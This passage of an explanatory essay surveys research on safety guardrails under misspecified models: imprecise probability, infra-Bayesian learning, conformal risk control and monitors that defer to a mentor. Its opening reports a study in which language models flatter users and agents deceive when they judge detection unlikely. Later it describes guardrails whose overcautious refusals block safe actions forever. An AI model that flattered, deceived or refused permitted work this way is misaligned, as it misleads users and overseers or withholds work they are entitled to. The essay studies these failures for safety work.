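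Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use this theory to explain why language models flatter, invent facts and deceive. Their first theorem is about sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. Raters approve of agreement with probability *p*_S and of an honest correction with probability *p*_H. The learner assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1, so it cannot represent raters who like both. If it agrees in a share π of cases, its best-fitting estimate of the approval for agreement is

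π · *p*_S + (1 − π) · (1 − *p*_H)

and it prefers to agree when this exceeds 0.5.

Suppose raters approve of 60 per cent of agreements and 80 per cent of corrections. A learner with a correct model would choose corrections. The misspecified learner, if it always agrees, estimates 0.6 for agreement, infers 0.4 for corrections and carries on agreeing. If it always corrects, it carries on correcting. Between these extremes, it learns to prefer agreement once it agrees more than 75 per cent of the time. The general result is:

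| Approval of agreement | Approval of corrections | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Corrects |
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Agrees |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Either one, depending on its history |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Can alternate for ever |

Rewarding honesty more than flattery is therefore not enough for this learner. Xu and colleagues get their result about invented facts by replacing agreement with fluency in the same formula.

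They tested the predictions on six models from four developers: two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In each trial, a simulated user made false statements, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree with the user or correct them. It then received a satisfaction score of 0 or 1, drawn with one of the two probabilities. The prompt included the last ten interactions and an instruction to maximise this score. The researchers tried a ten-by-ten grid of probabilities, with 50 steps and ten repetitions for each pair.

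The results broadly matched the table. The median rate of sycophancy was close to zero when only corrections usually earned a point, and close to 100% when only agreement did. The rate varied widely when both usually earned a point, and the models switched most often when both usually failed.

However, a model could follow a much simpler rule and repeat an action only if it has just earned a point. It would then also switch often when both actions usually fail. If both actions succeed 20 per cent of the time, it would switch after 80 per cent of steps, compared with 20 per cent if both succeed 80 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues assume that training makes the models confuse approval with agreement, but do not measure whether it does. They could have asked each model to estimate both probabilities after seeing its history, and checked whether the estimates added up to about 1.

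### Deception and the limits of prompting

The theorem on deception concerns an agent that can act honestly for a payoff of 10, or try to deceive for 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of being caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

The true probability is higher than this, but the agent considers only a fixed range of values. If the whole range lies below 0.45, the agent always deceives, because its estimate can't rise above the top of the range however often it fails. It never deceives if the whole range lies above 0.45.

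If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is an equilibrium but deception is still rationalizable. An agent that never deceives gets no data about the risk, so it could hold any belief in the range. But an exact Bayesian learner would stop deceiving after finitely many attempts, because every attempt gives evidence about the risk, however rare attempts are.

In the experiment, the same six models played this game with eleven true probabilities of being caught, from 0 to 1. The "overconfident" agents deceived nearly every time, even when failure was almost certain, while the "pessimistic" ones almost never did, even when there was no risk. A third group deceived less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely when the probability of being caught was above 0.45.

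The prompts largely explain this. They told the overconfident agents that the risk was below 10 per cent and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They told the pessimistic agents that the risk was above 90 per cent and that safety was their highest priority. They told the third group to use the observed frequency of failure, but to keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. That group may also have tried again because its failures had dropped out of the ten-step history. The experiment shows that an instruction can outweigh contrary evidence in a model's context. It gives no evidence that ordinary training creates such fixed ranges, or that they cause deception outside the game.

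Xu and colleagues use their theory to criticise the guaranteed-safety framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. They point out that a proof is only as good as its model, and they object that the verifier checks a fixed policy and model while a deployed agent keeps learning. They would instead call a system safe only if none of its rationalizable actions are unsafe.

Their point about learning is good, since the pooled accident rate can pass a check at 1 per cent high load and fail at 5 per cent. But their point about wrong models also applies to their own definition. Calculating which actions are rationalizable generally requires knowing the true results of every action, and someone who knew those would not need to learn them. Their definition would also count as safe a system that caused one explosion and never another.

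They recommend designing agents that cannot represent dangerously optimistic beliefs, for example by setting a minimum on the risk estimates that a risk-assessing module can output. This could work for actions that designers always want to forbid, such as deceiving an operator. But a general guardrail with a minimum risk estimate of 0.002 and a risk limit of 0.001 would block every action.

### When refusals keep a fear alive

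A system can also overestimate a risk indefinitely. Suppose the reactor's model class does distinguish between loads, and the controller assigns a credence of 0.9 to an accident rate of 0.0001 at high load and 0.1 to a rate of 0.05. The average rate is 0.0051, so the guardrail refuses high load. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about low load, so running the plant there never changes the credences. If high load is in fact safe, the guardrail will refuse it forever, even though the true hypothesis is in the class and has most of the credence. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*.

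Thirty-six hours at high load without an accident would bring the average below the limit, but the controller's credences imply a 9 per cent chance of an accident during those hours. Deferring to a mentor who runs the plant at high load would provide the data but would not reduce the risk of collecting them.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves that some such dilemmas have no solution without help. The agent either follows a trained policy or abstains for a reward of zero, and abstaining tells it nothing about what the policy would have earned. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always follows the policy at its first opportunity can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall per decision shrinks to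 zero, because the agent must either risk a catastrophe by trying the policy or never try it and perhaps give up a reward of 1 every time.

Liaw and Plaut can do better when some situations are familiar, because they assume that rewards change only gradually as a situation gets farther from the familiar ones. Their algorithm tries the policy only within a trusted region, and its average shortfall tends to zero if situations come from one fixed distribution. The bound on the shortfall grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation.

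For the reactor, a similar assumption would let engineers raise the load in small steps. Suppose they know that each percentage point of load adds at most 0.0002 to the hourly accident rate. By the rule of three, about 6,000 hours without an accident at one load support the conclusion that the rate there is below 0.0005. The engineers can then raise the load by 2.5 points without the rate exceeding 0.001. Each step takes at least eight months. The method also fails if the pump seizes suddenly above a certain load, and that sort of danger was the reason for caution.

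In experiments, too much caution kept learning agents from discovering safe options. In a maze described in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent could take a short path where a guard sometimes appeared, or a longer one whose safety cost was within the limit. When the guard appeared rarely enough, a risk-averse agent took neither, which the paper attributes to overestimating the cost of the long path. A version that explored more optimistically learned to take the long path. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from a pessimistic policy, which it can train on existing data, and improves it during use. It kept to its safety constraint while learning, including on real hardware. An agent with too little optimism failed to expand the region it knew to be safe, while one with too much explored so widely that its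 total reward fell. Both papers limit an accumulated cost, so an agent can learn from small costs before it reaches the limit, whereas a reactor may explode without any smaller incidents to learn from first.

Exploration does not help the controller that pools its accidents. If it tried high load in a random 1 per cent of hours, it would again learn a rate of 0.0006. Its designers have to add load to the model. They could discover this need by comparing accident rates across every condition the log records, but they would still need accidents to compare, or data from elsewhere, such as other plants that have run at high load for years.

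The controller that refuses high load already has the right hypotheses. If the suspected danger is in the pump, engineers could distinguish between the hypotheses by testing a spare pump outside the plant, as they could with the relief valve.

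## Guarantees that do not assume a true hypothesis

Testing a spare pump can help designers decide between hypotheses they already have, but it can't reveal a danger that none of those hypotheses describes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that Bayesian predictions have bounded loss even without realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those considered. However, the existing proofs that an idealised Bayesian agent acts well require that assumption. Several methods offer guarantees about harm under weaker assumptions, but all of them still require some assumptions.

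### Sets of probabilities

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions that someone uses in place of a single one. Convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on either color less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the bets on red and black from the second urn together always pay $100, so their values should add up to $100. But if the probability of red can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and people value each bet by its worst-case probability of winning, both bets are worth $40. Uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to is called *Knightian*.

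A simple credal set for a guardrail starts from one hypothesis and lets a share ε of the truth be anything at all. Statisticians call this *contamination*. If the hypothesis gives harm a probability *p*, the worst case is that harm is certain in the unknown share, which makes its probability

(1 − ε)*p* + ε

If the reactor's cooling system is sound, *p* is 0.0001. With ε = 0.001, the worst case is 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001, or about 0.0011, and 91 per cent of that comes from ε. The action passes a threshold of 0.01 but fails one of 0.001. Even when *p* = 0, the worst case is ε, so no action can pass unless ε is below the threshold.

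In return, the hypothesis no longer has to be true. Model X, which leaves out the valve fault, gives an hourly explosion probability of 0.000000001 when the true value is 0.0001, so it understates the danger by a factor of 100,000. With ε = 0.001, the worst-case probability is 0.001, which overstates the danger tenfold.

It is hard to justify a value for ε. The everyday log fits X perfectly, so it provides no evidence about the size of the unknown share. Showing from clean trials alone that ε is below one in a million would take about three million trials. The contamination also accumulates over time. A worst case of 0.0011 per hour gives a 67 per cent probability of harm over a thousand hours, compared with 10 per cent for *p* alone.

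Using the same ε for every action does not help the controller choose between actions either, because the formula then ranks them exactly as *p* does. The designers would need a larger ε for unfamiliar actions, such as setting a load the plant has never run at.

Shutting the plant down can also fail the test, because the unknown share might include a disaster that the shutdown would not prevent. ARIA's original thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme suggests a specification that avoids this by counting only harm that would not have happened if the AI system had done nothing. If a blocked vent line would burst the reactor at any feed rate, the burst would then not count against raising the feed rate. Unknown dangers that only the action would trigger still count, so the designers still need an ε for those.

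*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the credal set from several training sets, and derives error bounds with and without realizability. A designer could use logs from several plants as the training sets. But if none of those plants has had the valve fault, a credal set that contains only mixtures of what the logs show won't include the fault either.

### Planning against the worst case

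A *Markov decision process* describes an environment as a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them after each action. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces each of these probability distributions with a credal set, and the planner assumes the worst distribution in the set at every step.

Suppose a reactor can be normal, hot or exploded, and explodes only if it is already hot. Each hour, a hot reactor explodes with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02. A normal reactor becomes hot with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02 if the controller holds the feed rate, and between 0.01 and 0.1 if it raises the rate. The planner works backwards from the last hour and takes the upper end of each range. For a reactor that starts normal, the worst-case probability of an explosion within two hours is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 for holding the rate and 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 for raising it.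 A guardrail with a limit of 0.001 for the two hours would allow only holding.

The state "hot" may cover thousands of different temperature patterns. The planner doesn't need to know how heat moves through the pipes, only that the ranges hold for every pattern. According to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an agent can merge states like this and still have performance guarantees for the detailed process. This weakens the realizability assumption considerably, but the ranges still have to be right. If a stuck valve raises the probability of an explosion in a hot hour to 0.5, the bound of 0.0004 is false.

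*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) notes that most research on learning in robust decision processes assumes sets of a particular shape, centred on a known kind of process such as a simulator, and takes its training data from that centre. These methods therefore need an accurate simulator and a model class that contains it.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in particular as sets of possible behaviours, because an accurate model of a person would be too complex for anyone to inspect. The world model would list what each person might do, and the verifier would check the specification for every combination of these behaviours. The most demanding option on their scale of world models is to use no model and require the specification to hold in all possible worlds. A claim about a program's outputs could meet that requirement, unlike a claim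 about a reactor's pressure.

### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

The robust planner needs its ranges in advance. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which lets an agent consider many sets of ranges and learn which ones hold.

In Appel and Kosoy's version, a *model* *M* assigns a credal set *M*(*a*) to each action *a*. An environment is *consistent* with *M* if, after any history, the actual distribution of results for each action *a* lies in *M*(*a*). Within those sets, the distribution may change between rounds and may depend on the agent's earlier actions. A model is *true* if the environment is consistent with it, so several models can be true at once. The value of an action under *M* is its lowest expected reward over *M*(*a*), and the best action is the one with the highest value.

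For example, suppose the controller earns 0.5 for every hour it holds the feed rate. Model 1 is only the claim that raising the rate earns at least 0.7 on average, whatever the conditions, and Model 2 is the claim that it earns at least 0.3. If Model 1 is true, raising the rate has the highest guaranteed value, 0.7. If only Model 2 is true, holding the rate has the highest guaranteed value, 0.5. If raising the rate earns 0.9, both models are true, although neither describes the cooling system.

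The agent therefore needs only one true description in its class, and that description can be partial. This also helps with the two neighbouring plants whose controllers could not fit inside each other's model classes. A model that specifies only that the neighbour's demand stays between two and five megawatts can be true without containing the neighbour's controller.

Learning with sets raises a difficulty that ordinary Bayesian updating avoids. If the agent updates each distribution in a set separately, it may abandon a plan that it correctly judged best beforehand. The full theory prevents this by giving each distribution a weight λ and an offset *b*, so that its value is

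λ × (expected reward) + *b*

Suppose a distribution assigns an alarm probability 0.2, and the agent earns 1 if there is no alarm. If the alarm sounds, λ falls from 1 to 0.2 and *b* rises from 0 to 0.8, the expected reward from the outcome that did not happen. The agent's remaining choices can now change this distribution's value by at most 0.2, so a distribution that made the alarm unlikely has less influence on those choices. The agent then rescales all the values. If the set contains a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

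### What an infra-Bayesian learner can guarantee

The guarantees limit *regret*. Against a true model *M* over *T* rounds, regret is *T* times the best worst-case reward per round under *M*, minus the agent's expected total reward in the least favourable environment consistent with *M*. If regret grows more slowly than *T*, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the best value that any true model guarantees. In the example, this value is 0.7, even though 0.9 is available. Kosoy describes this weaker benchmark as a trade-off for weaker assumptions.

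Kosoy's thesis proves that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds for models with a suitable linear structure. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights without knowing how many people will drive to the beach and how many to the cinema. Each hypothesis specifies only the expected total number of drivers, because how they divide between the two destinations may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

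Appel and Kosoy extend the results to robust decision processes. With *S* states, *A* actions and *H* steps per episode, regret over *T* episodes is at most about

*H* · √(*S*³*AT*)

apart from constants and logarithms. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, this is about 707 · √*T*. The benchmark is at most 1 per episode, so the bound is uninformative for the first half a million episodes. The average shortfall falls below 0.01 only after about five billion.

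The method makes its forecasts with a kind of prediction market, in which each model is a gambler betting against the current forecast. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the gamblers' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A true model would profit steadily from forecasts that contradict it, but its wealth cannot exceed that fixed total, so the forecasts cannot contradict it for long. The error in each round is the squared Hellinger distance, which lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 models and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the total error over all rounds is at most ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05), or about 10.6.

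Underestimating the risk of a rare catastrophe adds little to that total. Suppose a true model assigns an explosion a probability of 0.0001, but the forecast matches X's figure of 0.000000001. The error is only about 0.00005 per round. Like the bound for a Solomonoff predictor, this bound therefore allows the forecast to stay that wrong for about 210,000 rounds, in which about 21 explosions would be expected.

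Regret is also a poor measure of irreversible harm. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an explosion adds at most 1 to regret in the round when it happens, and a regret of 100 could consist of a hundred explosions. If the first explosion closed the plant permanently, no model that guaranteed a positive reward in every round would be true, so the benchmark would be zero and any behaviour would meet it.

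Computation is a further obstacle. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for robust decision processes is not efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √*T* in this setting.

### The first infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, for small problems whose state doesn't change. In the main experiment, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. One gives a point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the agent can also lose 1,000 points by pulling the 0.7 arm. The reported losses imply a 1 per cent chance of this at each pull and 100 pulls per run.

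The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm gives more reward, but none to whether the world is risky. It compares the arms by their worst case across risky and non-risky worlds. The Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the world being risky and chooses the arm with the higher expected reward.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
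| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When most worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior. It still had some catastrophes, because it had to pull the arms to learn which one was dangerous. When most worlds were safe, its regret was 39.6, which means it chose the worse arm about 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian agent lost about 15 points per run to catastrophes on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lost more points than it saved. If the penalty for a catastrophe had been 10,000 points instead of 1,000, caution would have been worth it.

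In another of their tests, each arm's probability of paying out may change every round within a known range, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It would not switch even if the first arm paid more for years. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive. This much caution seems excessive for a pump, which is not an adversary.

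These experiments support infra-Bayesianism as protection against a bad prior. They don't test it against an unmodelled danger, because the agent's hypotheses included the trap. Aryal and colleagues also report that regret still grows in proportion to time, and that large model classes and continuous states remain unsolved.

### Imprecise probability in ARIA's programme

ARIA's original thesis called for a single mathematical framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and its May 2026 thesis keeps that aim. The 2026 thesis uses the progression from deterministic to probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic models" as one measure of which systems the programme can verify. ARIA says the mathematicians it has funded include specialists in imprecise probability, and Appel and Kosoy acknowledge ARIA's support for their work on regret bounds.

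Under the original thesis, AI systems would also search for the worst way of resolving the unknowns in a model. The thesis classified this method as Level 7 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of verifiers, and as meeting their definition of guaranteed safe AI. If the search misses the worst case, the bound can be too low, as can also happen with the plausible set. ARIA's current demonstration projects concern software and hardware, so they are unlikely to show soon whether imprecise models work for systems such as chemical plants.

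### Limits from past cases

*Conformal risk control* needs no model of the plant. It takes any estimate of harm, however poor, and uses past cases to choose the threshold. Suppose the operators have records of *n* past actions. Each record contains the guardrail's estimate and whether the action caused harm. For any threshold, let *k* be the number of harmful actions that the guardrail would have allowed. The operators choose the highest threshold for which

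(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *r*

where *r* is the rate of harm they will accept. The probability that the guardrail allows the next action and that it causes harm is then at most *r*. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new case as a failure in advance.

With 1,999 records and *r* = 0.01, the threshold may let through at most 19 of the harmful actions. With fewer than 99 records, the guardrail has to refuse everything, even if none of the actions caused harm. For *r* = 0.000001, it needs at least 999,999 records to allow any action.

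These guarantees assume *exchangeability* instead of realizability, which means that any order of the new and old cases is equally likely. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail misjudges breaks this assumption, because its proposals no longer resemble the recorded cases. The records also have to include the outcomes of actions the guardrail would refuse. Nobody sees those outcomes once the guardrail is in use, so its log is not a fair sample for the next adjustment.

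The limit also holds only on average over cases. If the plant needs high load in only 1 per cent of hours, a guardrail with *r* = 0.001 could allow high load every time, like the controller that pooled its accidents.

### Tests that stay valid at every check

Conformal risk control sets a threshold once, but operators usually want to watch the evidence as it comes in. In an ordinary test, repeated checking raises the chance of a false result. A test based on betting avoids this. To test whether the probability of harm is at least *r* in every hour, the operators start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1/(1 − *r*) after each hour without harm. If harm occurs, they lose the stake. If the probability is at least *r* in every hour, the stake does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20.

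For *r* = 0.01, the stake reaches 20 after 299 clean hours, about as many as the rule of three requires. The operators can check the stake every hour and stop as soon as it reaches 20. But if conditions vary, this shows only that the probability was below 0.01 in some of those hours, and it provides no evidence about loads at which the plant has not run.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a test of this kind for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflows. For each proposed change, the test compares the old and new versions on scored tasks and bets that the new one is not unacceptably worse. It accepts the change once the stake is high enough. Gao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably worse. Across three benchmarks and two language models, an average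 of 2.8 per cent of accepted changes made the agent worse, compared with 45.6 per cent when the agent accepted every change with a higher test score.

Their proof assumes that the tasks come from one fixed distribution and that reusing them inflates the scores by no more than a chosen amount. It also concerns average scores. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so a change that caused a catastrophe in one task out of 100,000 would lower the average by at most 0.00001. If the change raised scores on ordinary tasks by more than that on average, the test could correctly accept it.

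### Reserving credence for "none of the above"

Designers can also add a *catch-all* hypothesis, "none of the above", to the model class. Updating its probability by Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, but a hypothesis that stands for everything unforeseen makes no definite predictions. If the designers gave it a vague forecast that scored 0.01 nats per reading worse than the best hypothesis, a prior of 5 per cent would shrink to about two in a million after 1,000 readings. Tempering the posterior would slow this decline but not stop it.

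If the designers instead fix the catch-all's probability at 5 per cent regardless of the data, they have to decide how probable harm is when the catch-all applies. Assuming that harm is certain gives the contamination formula with ε = 0.05, so no action passes a threshold of 0.01. Assuming a lower probability of harm would let more actions pass, but the data would not support that assumption.

### Deferring when every hypothesis predicts badly

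A catch-all seems more useful as a reason to ask for help than as a term in an average. The guardrail can compare its hypotheses with an outside forecaster, such as a neural network that keeps learning from the log. For each hypothesis, it divides the forecaster's probability for the data by the hypothesis's own. This is the test behind Kirschner and colleagues' confidence sets, so a true hypothesis's ratio has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20. The guardrail hands control to a mentor once every hypothesis's ratio has reached 20. If the model class contains the truth, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 5 per cent.

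This can detect everyday errors quickly. Suppose the only hypothesis were Y, which has the right explosion rate but slightly wrong temperatures. A forecaster that had learned the correct temperatures would gain 0.01 nats per reading, so the ratio would reach 20 after about 300 readings.

For X, the alarm would come too late to prevent the first explosion. Even if the forecaster knew the true probabilities, X's ratio would stay slightly below 1 until that explosion, and the guardrail would hand over control just after it.

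Recording more data can help if the danger gives warning. Suppose a valve that will eventually stick opens late in one out of ten monthly tests, while X gives a late opening a probability of one in 10,000. If the log includes opening times, the first late opening multiplies the ratio by about 1,000 and triggers the alarm. ARIA's original thesis proposed this kind of monitoring, especially for the claims on which a safety proof depends. It also called for a backup controller that performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations. Neither measure helps with a pump that seizes without warning, and a long period without alarms is no evidence that the pump won't seize.

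The table compares what each method needs with what it offers.

| Method | Assumption in place of realizability | Guarantee | Weakness with a rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The hypothesis is right except for a share of at most ε | Harm has a probability of at most (1 − ε)*p* + ε | No action passes unless ε is below the threshold, and ordinary data cannot establish a small ε |
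| Robust decision process | The true probabilities stay within known ranges at every step | A limit on harm for a whole plan | An unforeseen fault can lie outside the ranges, and wide ranges block useful actions |
| Infra-Bayesian learning | At least one partial description in the class is true | Average reward eventually reaches the best worst case under any true model | The limit on regret permits catastrophes during learning, and the known algorithms do not scale |
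| Conformal risk control | New cases are comparable to past ones with known outcomes | Harm from allowed actions stays below a chosen average rate | It needs about a million records for a rate of one in a million, and an agent can change the cases |
| Continually valid test | The tested conditions also apply in use | A limit on false conclusions, however often anyone checks | It needs as many clean trials as an ordinary test |
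| Fixed catch-all | The reserved credence and its assumed probability of harm are high enough | An average that allows for unknown dangers | Both figures are guesses, and a large reserve blocks every action |
| Misfit detection with deferral | Errors show up in the data before harm occurs, and the mentor is safe | A limit on false alarms, but none on missed dangers | The catastrophe may be the first sign of misfit |
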